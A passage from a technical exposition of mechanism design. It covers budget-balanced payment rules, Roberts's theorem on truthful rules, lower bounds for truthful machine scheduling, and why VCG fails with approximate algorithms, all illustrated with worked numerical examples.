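Rebates can also seem unfair. The housemate who values the car at 8 gets back 1.25, while the one who values it at 5 gets 2, although neither uses the car. Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026), in *Endogenous shareholding auctions*, ask when a designer can share the profit without anyone envying another bidder's result. If the number of identical items is fixed, only VCG achieves this. If the designer also decides how many to produce, at a rising marginal cost, the auction can pay every bidder an equal share of its profit while keeping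 honesty a dominant strategy. Such an auction differs from VCG only if there are at least three different marginal costs.

### Public projects with many players

Rebates are harder to design for a public project, because the decision depends on the sum of everyone's values. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) considers $n$ people deciding whether to build something that costs 1. Each person values it between 0 and 1, and if they don't build, each keeps $1/n$. The budget identity is the same as above, with the largest total value in place of the smallest total cost.

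The accounts would balance exactly if each person's free term could include a share of the *shortfall*, the amount by which the reported values fall short of 1. But the shortfall depends on everybody's report, and a person's free term cannot depend on their own. Guo's mechanism therefore estimates the shortfall for each person by replacing the missing report with each of the others' reports in turn and averaging. It estimates the error of this estimate in the same way and adds it back, then does the same for the error that remains, and so on. After $m$ rounds the remaining error is at most the average report divided by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$, apart from a small correction. A surcharge, which also leaves out the person's own report, then prevents any deficit.

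Guo proves that the share of the total value lost in the worst case falls to zero as the number of people grows, which had been an open question since 2012. The share falls extremely slowly, in proportion to $1/\log\log n$. With a million people, the mechanism uses about ten rounds, and $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{10}$ is only 2.9, so the error could still be a third of an average report. An earlier mechanism of Guo's guarantees just over half of the possible value for any number of people, which is the better proven guarantee for any group of realistic size.

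### Ignoring one player

The designer can balance the budget exactly by giving up some efficiency. Cavallo describes a mechanism by Boi Faltings that picks the outcome that is best for only some of the players and gives the surplus to the rest. If the authority ignores town 3's costs, the totals for the other two are 12 at A, 13 at B and 11 at C, so the plant goes to C. Under the pivot rule, town 1 pays 3 and town 2 pays 2, and town 3 receives the 5. Town 3 can't affect anything by lying, and the other two face ordinary Groves payments. However, the plant goes to a site with a total cost of 18 instead of 15.

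### Honesty on average

The budget can also balance, with the plant still at the cheapest site, if honesty only has to be best on average. The *expected-externality mechanism*, which Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet developed in the 1970s, and which Kenneth Arrow also proposed, uses the beliefs that the designer and the players share about everyone's costs. Let $f$ be the efficient rule, and let

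$$\xi_i(r_i) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} c_j\big(f(r_i, c_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

be minus the cost that the other players can expect to bear if player $i$ reports $r_i$ and they are honest. The payment is

$$P_i = \xi_i(r_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \xi_j(r_j).$$

The first part gives player $i$ the average value of a Groves payment with a free term of zero. The second part doesn't depend on player $i$'s report, so it acts as a free term. Across all the payments, each $\xi_i$ is added once and subtracted $n-1$ times with a weight of $1/(n-1)$, so the payments always sum to zero.

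In a two-player version of the chore example, each player's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 4. If player 1 reports $r_1$, player 2 does the chore whenever its own cost is below $r_1$, so player 2's expected cost is $r_1^2/8$. Player 1 therefore receives $(r_2^2 - r_1^2)/8$. If player 1's cost is 2 and player 2's is 4, player 1 does the chore and receives 1.5 from player 2.

A player with cost $c$ who reports $r$ has expected utility $-r^2/8 - c(1 - r/4)$, up to a constant, and this is highest at $r = c$. But if player 1 knew that player 2 would report 4, it would report 0, still do the chore, and receive 2 instead of 1.5.

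Honesty also depends on the players' beliefs. Suppose player 1 has a cost of 1 and thinks player 2's cost is at most 2, while the designer's formula assumes it can be as high as 4. Player 1 then does best to report 2.

Holmström points out that a version of the uniqueness theorem applies here too. If the players' costs are independent, every payment that makes honesty best on average must equal a Groves payment on average. The budget can balance because the payments no longer have to equal Groves payments for each separate set of reports.

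The mechanism's participation guarantee is also weaker. Cavallo notes that players gain from taking part on average, but some may end up worse off. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can in general be efficient, balanced and voluntary at once, even if honesty only has to be best on average.

### Uncertainty about the payment rule

Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, balances the budget by leaving bidders unsure which payment rule will apply. Before the bidding, the designer publishes several rules and a procedure for picking one afterwards without looking at the bids. The bidders know which rules are possible but not how likely each one is. Odahara assumes that each bidder judges the mechanism by the rule that is worst for them.

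Suppose three bidders value an item at 9, 6 and 1. In Vickrey's auction the first bidder pays 6, and the seller keeps it. Odahara replaces this with two rules:

| | Vickrey's auction | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 pays | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 pays | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Bidder 3 pays | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Payments sum to zero under both rules. The worst case for bidder 1 is rule A, where it pays 6, and the worst case for the other two is rule B, where they pay nothing. These worst-case payments equal those in Vickrey's auction, and the formulas keep them equal for all other bids, so a bidder who looks only at the worst case has the same reason to be honest as in that auction. Cavallo's rebates would return only 2.7 of the 6.

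The incentive to bid truthfully disappears if bidders think rule A has any chance of applying. Bidder 2 could bid 8 instead of 6 and still lose. This would raise bidder 1's payment under rule A to 8 and give bidder 2 4 instead of 3, while changing nothing under rule B, so bidder 2 would overbid. Odahara acknowledges this and calls ordinary rebates more robust wherever the operator may keep some of the money.

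The method can't balance any auction that would otherwise leave a surplus if the bidders know the exact probabilities. It still works if they know them only roughly, but the payments grow. In a version with three rules, each with at least a 4 in 15 chance, the winner pays 14 for an item worth 9 under one of the rules.

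## Which truthful rules do not minimise an affine function?

Holmström's uniqueness theorem concerns the payments that make honesty optimal under a given rule for picking the outcome. Such payments always exist for affine minimisers with positive weights, but not for every rule. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if players could have any costs and the rule can reach at least three outcomes, every truthful rule is an affine minimiser.

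Roberts's theorem concerns deterministic rules, where the same reports always lead to the same outcome. It makes two assumptions:

- Each player's cost for each outcome could be any real number, positive or negative.
- The list has at least three outcomes, and the rule picks each of them for some set of reports. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) calls this property non-imposition.

If some payments make such a rule $f$ truthful, then there are weights $w_i \ge 0$, not all zero, and offsets $g_a$ such that, for all reports,

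$$f(r) \in \arg\min_a \Big( \sum_i w_i\, r_i(a) + g_a \Big).$$

If only one weight is positive, that player gets whichever outcome it likes best at fixed prices.

The theorem does not apply to the three towns because it assumes that a town could have any costs, whereas a town's cost for a site can never be lower than its cost from importing, which is zero. The theorem therefore does not rule out other truthful rules for the authority.

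### From truthfulness to a weighted sum

Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, call Roberts's original proof "magical". Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan (2009) give two shorter proofs in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*. One adds an assumption about how much influence each player has. The other, outlined below, keeps Roberts's central idea without the added assumption.

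It begins with a property called *weak monotonicity*. Fix the other players' reports. Suppose that player $i$'s costs $c$ lead to outcome $a$ and that costs $c'$ would lead to $b$. The player faces the same price list in both cases, so honesty requires

$$P(a) - c(a) \ge P(b) - c(b) \quad\text{and}\quad P(b) - c'(b) \ge P(a) - c'(a).$$

Adding these cancels the payments and leaves

$$c'(b) - c(b) \le c'(a) - c(a).$$

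If a change in one player's costs moves the choice from $a$ to $b$, then $b$'s cost to that player cannot have risen by more than $a$'s. For example, when town 1 raises its reported cost for site A from 10 to 14 and the plant moves to B, A's cost has risen by 4 and B's by 0. The rest of the proof does not involve payments.

1. *A winner that improves for everyone still wins.* Suppose the rule picks $a$, and then $a$ becomes cheaper for every player relative to every other outcome. Change the players' reports one at a time. Weak monotonicity prevents each change from moving the choice away from $a$.
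2. *Two outcomes can be compared by their cost gaps alone.* Suppose the rule picks $a$ when $b$ costs each player $i$ an extra $d_i$. Then it never picks $b$ when $b$'s extra cost is higher than that for every player. If it did, we could write down reports in which $b$'s extra cost lay between the two and every other outcome was extremely expensive. Step 1 would then force the rule to pick both $a$ and $b$. So, ties aside, one of the two outcomes beats the other at every list of gaps $d$.
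3. *Comparisons form chains.* Suppose $a$ beats $b$ when $b$ costs $d$ more, and $b$ beats $e$ when $e$ costs $d'$ more. Then $a$ beats $e$ when $e$ costs $d + d'$ more. To see this, make all other outcomes extremely expensive. The rule cannot pick $e$, because $b$ beats it, and cannot pick $b$, because $a$ beats it.
4. *The chains produce the offsets.* Suppose $b$ costs every player the same amount more than $a$. At some amount the choice switches from $b$ to $a$. By step 3, the switching point for $a$ and $e$ is the sum of those for $a$ and $b$ and for $b$ and $e$. Each switching point is therefore the difference between two numbers, one for each outcome. After scaling, these numbers are the offsets.
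5. *The boundary is flat.* Subtract the switching points from the gaps. Step 3 then shows that the same set $S$ of adjusted gaps decides every pair of outcomes, and that the sum of two members of $S$ is also in $S$. Ties aside, a list of gaps is outside $S$ exactly when its negative is inside. If $d$ is in $S$, so is $d/2$, since otherwise $-d/2$ would be in $S$, and adding it to itself would put $-d$ there too. So $S$ contains the midpoint of any two of its members, and so does the set of their negatives. Two such sets can fill the whole space only if they meet along a flat boundary $\sum_i w_i d_i = 0$, whose coefficients are the weights. None of them is negative, because an outcome never gains from becoming more expensive.

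Steps 3 to 5 need a third outcome. With only two, the authority could build at whichever site most towns prefer, and pay nobody. No town could gain by lying, but this rule is not an affine minimiser, because two towns that each save 1 at site A outvote a third town that loses 100 there. With a third site, suppose the costs at A, B and C are 1, 2, 3 for town 1; 3, 1, 2 for town 2; and 2, 3, 1 for town 3. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle that step 3 rules out.

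The theorem also depends on utility being linear in money, and small departures from this leave even fewer truthful rules. The town in the earlier example has only 5 in hand and pays 2 for each unit it borrows. With a cost of 14 at site A and 4 at B, it would pay up to 7.5 to move the plant from A to B. If it already had to pay 5 for A, it would pay only 5 more for B. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) calls preferences "parallel" when a player's extra willingness to pay for one outcome over another does not depend on what the player already pays, so the town's preferences are not parallel.

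When every player has parallel preferences, a version of VCG uses willingness to pay instead of costs. Now suppose that players can have any parallel preferences and that all but one can also have preferences of another kind. If no player may lose by taking part and the designer never pays anyone, the only truthful rules with three or more outcomes let one player choose at fixed prices. The same result holds without those two conditions if each unit of money can have either of two values to a player, depending on the outcome, however close the two values are.

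### One job and a curved threshold

Restricting the players' possible costs allows more truthful rules. Suppose a designer gives a single job to player 1 if $c_1 \le c_2^2$ and to player 2 otherwise. The designer pays the winner its *threshold*, the highest cost it could have reported and still won, and pays the loser nothing.

With costs of 5 and 3, player 1 wins because 5 is less than $3^2 = 9$. It receives 9 and gains 4. Any report up to 9 would have brought it the same payment, and a higher one would have lost it the job. Player 2 could have won only by reporting less than its threshold of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and it would then have received 2.24 for a job that costs it 3. If player 1's cost had been 10, player 2 would have won and received $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Player 1 could still have taken the job by reporting 8, but it would have lost 1.

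The same argument works for every pair of costs. Player 1 in effect gets an offer of $c_2^2$ and player 2 an offer of $\sqrt{c_1}$. Neither player can affect its own offer. Except at a tie, the designer accepts on a player's behalf exactly when the offer is at least the reported cost, and accepts only one offer because $c_1 < c_2^2$ is equivalent to $c_2 > \sqrt{c_1}$. At a tie, player 2 is indifferent because its offer equals its cost.

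No affine minimiser makes the same choices as the square rule. An affine minimiser switches between the players where $w_1 c_1 + g_1 = w_2 c_2 + g_2$. This is a straight line, so equal increases in player 2's cost raise player 1's threshold by equal amounts. Under the square rule, raising player 2's cost from 1 to 2 raises the threshold by 3, but raising it from 2 to 3 raises the threshold by 5.

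Roberts's theorem requires at least three outcomes, and this example has only two. But the designer can add a third player and give the job to whoever has the smallest of $\sqrt{c_1}$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. With costs of 5, 3 and 4, player 1 still wins and still receives 9. There are now three outcomes, and the rule is truthful only because the domain is restricted so that a player bears no cost when somebody else does the job. When the proof of Roberts's theorem compares two outcomes, it gives every player a very high cost for all the others. That step fails here because, for example, player 3 cannot report a high cost for an outcome in which player 2 works.

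For a single job, weak monotonicity means that a player who wins at some cost would also win at any lower cost. Every rule with this property is truthful if it pays the winner its threshold. Weak monotonicity is also enough for several jobs, because Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that on any convex domain a weakly monotone rule has payments that make it truthful. The designer can therefore check whether a rule can be made truthful without constructing payments, but must compare every possible pair of reports. This check gives little idea of what the truthful rules look like.

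### All the truthful rules for two machines

For two machines and any number of tasks, Christodoulou and colleagues (2008) described the *decisive* truthful rules as concretely as Roberts's theorem describes its rules. A rule is decisive if either machine can force any allocation by reporting extreme enough times. Every decisive truthful rule divides the tasks into groups and allocates each group separately. It uses an affine minimiser for each group of two or more tasks. A task on its own goes to machine 1 if machine 1's reported time for it is below a threshold that depends only on machine 2's reported time for that task, as under the square rule.

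The reason lies in the machines' prices. In the earlier example, having different machines do the two tasks cost the designer an extra 3. Machine 1's prices were 9 for both tasks, 1 for task 1 alone and 2 for task 2 alone, so the price of the pair exceeded the sum of the separate prices by 6. If machine 2's times were $x$ and $y$ instead of 4 and 5, the three prices would be $x + y$, $x - 3$ and $y - 3$, and the difference would still be 6. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that this difference is constant in every decisive truthful rule for two tasks.

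If the constant is zero, the price of each task doesn't depend on the other task, and each task has its own threshold. If it is positive, as here, some reports put machine 1 at the boundary between getting both tasks and getting neither. Raising its time for one task and lowering its time for the other by the same amount keeps it at that boundary. Machine 2 must be at its boundary at the same reports, so its price for the pair can depend only on the sum of machine 1's two times. That price is also the sum of two functions, one of each time. Only linear functions with the same slope satisfy both requirements, and these give the prices of an affine minimiser.

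Decisiveness excludes some truthful rules, such as giving every task to the machine with the smaller total time, which never splits the tasks. This rule would count as an affine minimiser with infinite offsets for the split allocations, but the 2008 definition allows only finite ones. The theorem also allows negative times, because offsets can stop a machine from forcing an allocation if times must be non-negative. If giving a task to machine 1 has an offset of 5 and machine 2 needs 3 hours, machine 1 does not get the task even with a report of 0. For two tasks with non-negative times, Christodoulou and colleagues later used a fuller list, with slightly relaxed versions of both kinds of rule and two degenerate kinds.

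Nobody has a complete description for three or more machines, where machine 1's time for task 1 can affect which of the other machines gets task 3. For example, a rule can give task 3 to machine 1 if it is the fastest at it. Otherwise, the rule gives the task to machine 2 if machine 2's time for task 3 plus machine 1's time for task 1 is at most machine 3's time for task 3, and to machine 3 if not. If machines 1, 2 and 3 need 9, 4 and 6 hours for task 3, machine 2 gets it when machine 1 needs 1 hour for task 1, and machine 3 gets it when machine 1 needs 3 hours. Machine 1 has no reason to lie, because its payoff is the same whichever of the others does the work. The 2008 paper conjectures that affine minimisers and thresholds of this broader kind cover every decisive truthful rule.

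### Finishing as early as possible

The limits on truthful rules matter most when the designer wants to minimise something other than a sum. In the problem that Nisan and Ronen made central to the field, the designer wants to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last machine finishes. VCG minimises total working time instead, so it may give every task to a machine that is only slightly faster than the rest, as in the earlier example with tasks of 59 and 60 minutes. If there are $n$ machines and $n$ jobs, and each job takes 1 hour on one machine and $1 + \varepsilon$ hours on any other, VCG's schedule takes $n/(1 + \varepsilon)$ times as long as the best one. VCG's makespan is never more than $n$ times the shortest possible. If the best schedule finishes at time $T$, its total working time is at most $nT$, VCG's total is no larger, and no machine can work longer than the total.

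Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful rule has a better worst case, and proved it for two machines using weak monotonicity. Suppose three tasks each take 1 hour on either machine, and the rule gives task 1 to machine 1 and the other two to machine 2. Now let machine 1's times be 0.1 hours for task 1 and 1.1 hours for each of the others. Machine 1 has become faster at the task it had and slower at the others, so weak monotonicity requires it to get the same tasks as before. Machine 2 still works for 2 hours, but moving one of its tasks to machine 1 would finish everything in 1.2 hours. As machine 1's time approaches 0 for task 1 and 1 hour for each of the others, the ratio of these two finishing times approaches 2.

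If the rule had given all three tasks to machine 2, that machine's times could fall to 0.1 hours for one task and 0.99 hours for each of the others. Machine 2 would still get all three tasks and need 2.08 hours, while the best schedule would take 1.09 hours.

The characterisation for two machines gives the same bound with only two tasks. Christodoulou and colleagues also showed that VCG is the only two-machine rule that achieves this bound.

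With more than two machines, the lower bound rose over two decades from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.755 and then 3, but it remained a small constant however many machines there were. Weak monotonicity determines what happens to the machine whose times change, but with three or more machines it does not determine where a lost task goes. Christodoulou and colleagues avoided this problem in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* by making each task extremely slow on all but two machines, so that any rule with a reasonable guarantee must give the task to one of those two. This let them apply the two-machine characterisation to pairs of tasks and prove a lower bound of $1 + \sqrt{n-1}$, the first to grow with the number of machines.

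In 2023, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács completed the proof that no deterministic truthful rule guarantees a factor below $n$. Anastasiadis and colleagues describe the proof as combining carefully built instances, a partial characterisation for two machines and two tasks, and an induction on the number of machines. A designer with unlimited computing power could always find the best schedule if the rule did not have to be truthful. The bound applies even to such a designer, so the loss comes entirely from requiring truthfulness.

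The factor of $n$ is for the worst possible times, when each machine's time for each task can be anything. If each machine has only a private speed and the sizes of the tasks are public, Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos showed that a truthful rule can always minimise the makespan. If every task takes one of two known times, "low" or "high", Ron Lavi and Chaitanya Swamy found a truthful rule whose makespan is never more than twice the minimum, and proved that no truthful rule can guarantee less than 1.1 times the minimum. When times are random, under certain assumptions of independence and symmetry, VCG's ratio grows at most in proportion to $\log n / \log\log n$.

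### Letting chance decide

A designer can also get around the bound by using random numbers. Nisan and Ronen found a randomised rule for two machines with a factor of 7/4 instead of 2. How much randomisation could improve the factor for many machines remained an open question until the autumn of 2026. The answer depends on what truthfulness means when the outcome is random, and researchers use three definitions.

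A *universally truthful* mechanism picks a deterministic truthful mechanism at random, independently of the reports, and runs it. Honesty is best even for a player who knows which mechanism was drawn. A mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if honesty maximises each player's average utility over the random draws, whatever the others report. Every universally truthful mechanism is truthful in expectation, but the converse is false.

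Suppose a job takes 1 hour on machine 1 and 2 hours on machine 2, and the chance that a machine gets it is inversely proportional to the square of its reported time. If both report truthfully, machine 1 gets the job with probability 0.8. The designer can make honesty best on average by paying machine 1 an amount that depends on the reports but not on the draw. This payment is 3.01 if machine 1 reports 1 and rises to 3.14 if it reports 0. Reporting 0 would also make machine 1 certain to get the job, so its expected utility would fall from 2.21 to 2.14. But if machine 1 knew that the draw would give it the job with either report, it would report 0 for the higher payment.

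In the third notion, a *fractional* mechanism splits each task among the machines without randomness. The probabilities and average payments of any mechanism that is truthful in expectation define a truthful fractional one, whose makespan is no larger than the original's expected makespan. It can be smaller. For example, if a coin toss assigns an hour-long job to one of two machines, the makespan is always an hour, but splitting the job equally reduces it to half an hour. A lower bound for fractional mechanisms, measured against the best schedule that doesn't split tasks, therefore also holds for the other two kinds.

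The table compares proven lower and upper bounds on the ratio of each kind of rule's makespan to the best makespan. Here $o(n)$ is a term that becomes negligible compared with $n$ as $n$ grows.

| Work | Mechanisms its lower bound covers | Lower bound | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2026 | all three kinds | $2 - 1/n$ | universal: $0.837n$; in expectation: $(n+5)/2$; fractional: $(n+1)/2$ |
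| Anastasiadis and colleagues, September | universal, drawn from a discrete list | $0.086(n-1)$ | universal: $n/2 + o(n)$ |
| Anastasiadis and colleagues, November | all three kinds | $(n+1)/2$ | universal: $n/2 + o(n)$ |
| Wang and colleagues, November | all three kinds | $(n+1)/2$ | none new |
| Li, November | in expectation, and so universal | $(n+1)/2$ | in expectation: $(n+1)/2$ for $n \ge 7$ |

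The September bound was the first to grow with the number of machines, but its coefficient is so small that the bound exceeds the old one of $2 - 1/n$ only for 24 or more machines. Its proof also relied on the structure of deterministic truthful rules, so it does not apply to mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation, which need not be random mixtures of deterministic truthful ones.

In November, three papers closed most of the gap, each with a different proof. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) work with fractional mechanisms, while *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) works directly with the probabilities that a mechanism assigns. All three build on the same hard case, a star. Anastasiadis, Christodoulou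 and colleagues used generative AI to help develop their lower-bound proof.

One machine is the centre of the star, and only the centre can do one particular job in an hour. Each of the other $n-1$ machines shares one job with the centre. Either of the two can do that job in an hour, and any other machine would take far longer. The best schedule gives each shared job to the outer machine and finishes in one hour. A rule that treats machines alike and allocates each job separately gives the centre each shared job with probability one half, because both machines take the same time to do it. The centre's expected working time is then $1 + (n-1)/2 = (n+1)/2$.

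Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács had already used this calculation for rules that allocate each job separately. A rule that allocates the jobs jointly could identify the centre and avoid overloading it, so the new proofs had to show that truthfulness prevents this.

- Anastasiadis and colleagues put many identical jobs between every pair of machines and add dummy jobs that some machine can do in no time. In the limit, honesty on the part of both machines that compete for the same two jobs forces each machine's utility to be a sum over the identical jobs. For some centre and some star, the centre then keeps almost half the shared jobs.
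- Wang and colleagues measure how much a job's allocation changes when other jobs are present. By averaging over dummy jobs, they turn any truthful fractional mechanism into one with essentially the same guarantee in which no group of $n$ or more jobs has a joint effect. They then build a star from many tiny jobs and include each with probability $\rho$. As $\rho$ rises from zero, the best schedule quickly learns to share the work, but the centre's expected load is a polynomial in $\rho$ of degree at most $n-1$, and it cannot adjust as fast.
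- Li constructs a limiting version of the mechanism in which the chance that a machine gets a job depends only on the times for that job. The calculation for separate jobs then applies to the star as a whole.

The bound is exact for fractional mechanisms. The rule that splits each task in inverse proportion to the squares of the reported times was already known to guarantee $(n+1)/2$. Using these shares as probabilities can weaken the guarantee, because a machine may by chance receive several long tasks at once. An earlier method by Lu and Yu added up to 2, which is why the older guarantee is $(n+5)/2$. Li keeps each task's probabilities the same but correlates the draws, so that a machine's actual working time stays close to its average. For seven or more machines, this restores the guarantee of $(n+1)/2$.

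| Machines | Best deterministic factor | Best factor when truthful in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.506 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | between 2.5 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 | between 3 and 3.28 |
| 6 | 6 | between 3.5 and 3.63 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 |

For two machines, the exact factor is slightly above the 1.5 that would be possible if tasks could be split. For large $n$, the exact factor for universally truthful mechanisms is unknown. The best known one has a factor that exceeds $(n+1)/2$ by an amount that grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{n \log n}$. It is also unknown whether mechanisms that stay truthful when agents know the random draw must have a worse factor than mechanisms that are truthful only on average.

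## What if the minimum is only approximated?

The proof that honesty is optimal requires the designer to choose an outcome that exactly minimises the affine objective. For the three towns this means comparing four totals, but larger problems can be too hard for any computer to solve exactly. In a *combinatorial auction*, a seller offers many different items at once, such as radio spectrum licences, and bidders may want particular combinations of them. With five bidders and thirty items, there are $5^{30}$ ways to hand out everything, about $9 \times 10^{20}$, and one bidder's full report lists values for more than a billion sets of items. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the problem's size.

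Faster algorithms can still find good allocations. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, call a mechanism *VCG-based* if it uses such an algorithm to choose the outcome and keeps the payment formula unchanged. They show that these mechanisms are hardly ever truthful.

### A quick rule for the towns

Suppose the authority builds at the site whose largest reported cost is smallest, and counts its own cost of 30 as the cost of importing. The largest costs are 10 at A, 9 at B and 7 at C, so the plant goes to C, for a total cost of 18 instead of the minimum of 15. The authority still uses Groves payments with equal weights. Town 1 receives $H_1 - 12$ and bears a cost of 6, so its utility is $H_1 - 18$.

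If town 1 reports 1 for site A instead of 10, the largest reported cost there falls to 3 and the plant goes to A. The town receives $H_1 - 5$ and bears its true cost of 10, so its utility is $H_1 - 15$, a gain of 3.

The payment still makes town 1's utility equal to its free term minus the total cost, whichever rule picks the site. But an honest report no longer leads the authority to the smallest total, so the town gains whenever a lie makes the rule pick a site with a lower total cost. Towns 2 and 3 have the same incentive, and either could also move the plant to A by reporting 11 for both B and C.

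The lie happens to help the region here, but town 1 must send its report without seeing the others'. If site A cost each of the other towns 6, honest reports would still put the plant at C, for a total cost of 18. Reporting 1 for A would move the plant to A, for a total cost of 22, and town 1 would lose 4. No single report is best in both cases, so town 1 again has to guess what the others will report.

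Rounding, a standard way to speed up an algorithm, causes the same problem. Nisan, in a 2014 survey, gives an example with two identical units and two bidders, each of whom values one unit at 1.9 and both at 3.1. The algorithm rounds these values down to 1 and 3, so it gives both units to one bidder, who pays 3.1 and gains nothing. If that bidder instead claims to value one unit at 3, the algorithm gives each bidder one unit. The bidder who lied then pays 1.2, which is what the other bidder loses by getting one unit instead of two, and gains 0.7. Calculating the payments from the rounded values does not restore truthfulness either.

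The most a player can gain by lying is the amount by which the outcome chosen under honest reports exceeds the minimum, divided by the player's weight. A better algorithm therefore weakens the incentive to lie. However, computer scientists usually measure an algorithm's error as a percentage of the total, and a small percentage of the total can be a large amount for one player. Such an error can also make the payments badly wrong, because a pivot payment is the difference between two large totals. If the other bidders could get 1,000 without a certain bidder and get 990 with it, that bidder should pay 10, but a 3% error in the first figure is 30. According to Nisan, this happened in the US Federal Communications Commission's auction to buy back spectrum from television broadcasters. Its software provably reached 97% efficiency, but the VCG formula gave nonsensical results, including negative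 payments.

### Why almost every shortcut fails

For combinatorial auctions, Nisan and Ronen prove that a VCG-based mechanism can be truthful only if its algorithm is *maximal in its range*. The range is the set of allocations the algorithm ever chooses, and the algorithm must pick the best allocation in that set, except possibly at reports where two allocations tie. The theorem covers deterministic algorithms and also holds with weights and offsets. It assumes that each bidder cares only about its own items, that extra items never lower a bidder's value, and that bidders' values have no upper limit.

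Truthfulness directly implies only that no single bidder can improve the total by changing its report. The proof extends this to joint changes by all bidders, starting from the assumption that a truthful rule picks allocation $x$ when a better allocation $y$ is in its range.

1. Start with reports that lead the rule to $y$. Replace them, one bidder at a time, with the bidder's true values plus an enormous bonus for getting its share of $y$. The rule must keep choosing $y$, or a bidder would gain by sending one of these two reports when the other was true.
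2. Remove the bonuses one bidder at a time. At each step $y$ is still the best allocation in the range, and a bidder could secure it by claiming the bonus again. A truthful rule must therefore choose $y$ without the bonus.
3. All bidders now report their true values and the rule picks $y$, which contradicts the assumption that it picks $x$.

An inexact algorithm that is truthful with VCG payments must therefore sometimes make choices that look absurd. Since it is maximal in its range but not always optimal, some allocation is missing from the range. If each bidder wants exactly the items it would get in that allocation, the mechanism leaves at least one bidder without an item that nobody else wants. Nisan and Ronen call a mechanism *reasonable* if it never withholds an item from the only bidder who wants it. Most natural inexact algorithms are reasonable, so they are not truthful with VCG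 payments.

The corresponding result for costs is more restrictive. Suppose a buyer wants to broadcast a film from one computer to several others and must buy a tree of privately owned links. A truthful VCG-based mechanism for this problem either always finds the cheapest tree or can make choices arbitrarily far from the cheapest. Suppose the rule misses the cheapest tree in some case, and the cost of every link outside that tree then keeps rising. The owners' utilities cannot rise as their costs rise, so the rule can never switch to the cheapest tree, however expensive the alternatives become. The theorem requires costs without an upper limit, owners who care only about their own links, and a network in which no owner's links are indispensable.

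### Choosing exactly from a shorter list

The whole proof still holds if the designer fixes a shorter list of outcomes before anyone reports and finds the exact minimum over that list. If the authority considers only B and C, it builds at B, for a total of 17. Town 1 would still prefer the plant at A, but it cannot get the plant there by changing its report, and moving it to C would lower the town's utility from $H_1 - 17$ to $H_1 - 18$.

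With this list, both sites might cost the towns 1,000, and the authority would still have to pick one. Adding the option to import limits the total to 30. The broadcaster has no such alternative, since every tree except the cheapest can become arbitrarily expensive.

In auctions, a good short list of allocations can guarantee a fixed share of the best total value. Suppose a seller with $m$ identical units and $n$ bidders packs the units into $n^2$ equal bundles and runs VCG on the bundles. The result is always worth at least half as much as the best allocation. To see this, take the bidder who gets the most units in the best allocation. This bidder gets at least $m/n$ units.

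- If that bidder accounts for at least half the total value, giving it everything is good enough, and that allocation is on the list.
- Otherwise, take its units away and use them to round the other bidders' shares up to whole bundles. Each needs fewer than $m/n^2$ extra units, so there are enough.

No list can guarantee more than half of the best total within a reasonable time. If the list leaves out some split of the units between two bidders, each bidder might value its share in that split at 1 and anything smaller at 0. The best total is then 2, but the list offers at most 1. If the list contains every split, finding the best one takes too long when there are billions of units.

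The guarantees are much weaker when the items differ. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) determines how well a fixed list can do when the amount of information bidders send is polynomial in the number of items, $m$. For arbitrary values, the best possible total can exceed the mechanism's by a factor of about $m/\log m$. Algorithms that ignore incentives achieve a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. With 1,024 items, logarithms to base 2 and no constant factors, the two factors are 102 and 32.

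The list comes from dividing the items into chunks in many ways. Each bidder receives some chunks from one of these divisions. With enough divisions, any small group of especially valuable items will probably fall into separate chunks in at least one of them, so the mechanism can assign those items well. An earlier method used a single division and did worse. Weights and offsets don't improve the worst-case guarantee, because ordinary VCG over the same list does at least as well.

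Nobody has ruled out that a deterministic mechanism with other payments could do better for arbitrary values, if truthfulness means only that honesty is best when the other bidders follow their instructions. This is weaker than requiring honesty to be best whatever the others do. The difference matters when reports are too long to send at once, because the auctioneer must then ask questions in turn. Lavi and Swamy, in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, illustrate it with a second-price auction in which one bidder speaks first. The second bidder plans to say 20 if the first bids above 5, and 2 otherwise. A first bidder with a value of 8 then loses by being honest, but by bidding 5 would win, pay 2 and gain 6.

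Qiu (2026) proves in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* that if honesty must be best even against such plans, the fixed list's guarantee of $m/\log m$ is optimal, up to a constant factor, among deterministic mechanisms that never pay bidders or make honest bidders lose. For "gross substitutes", a class of values for which polynomial communication is enough to find the exact optimum, VCG is truthful as long as the other bidders follow their instructions. Qiu shows that even for this class, the guarantee under the stricter standard must worsen at least in proportion to $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$.

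### Choosing exactly from a list of lotteries

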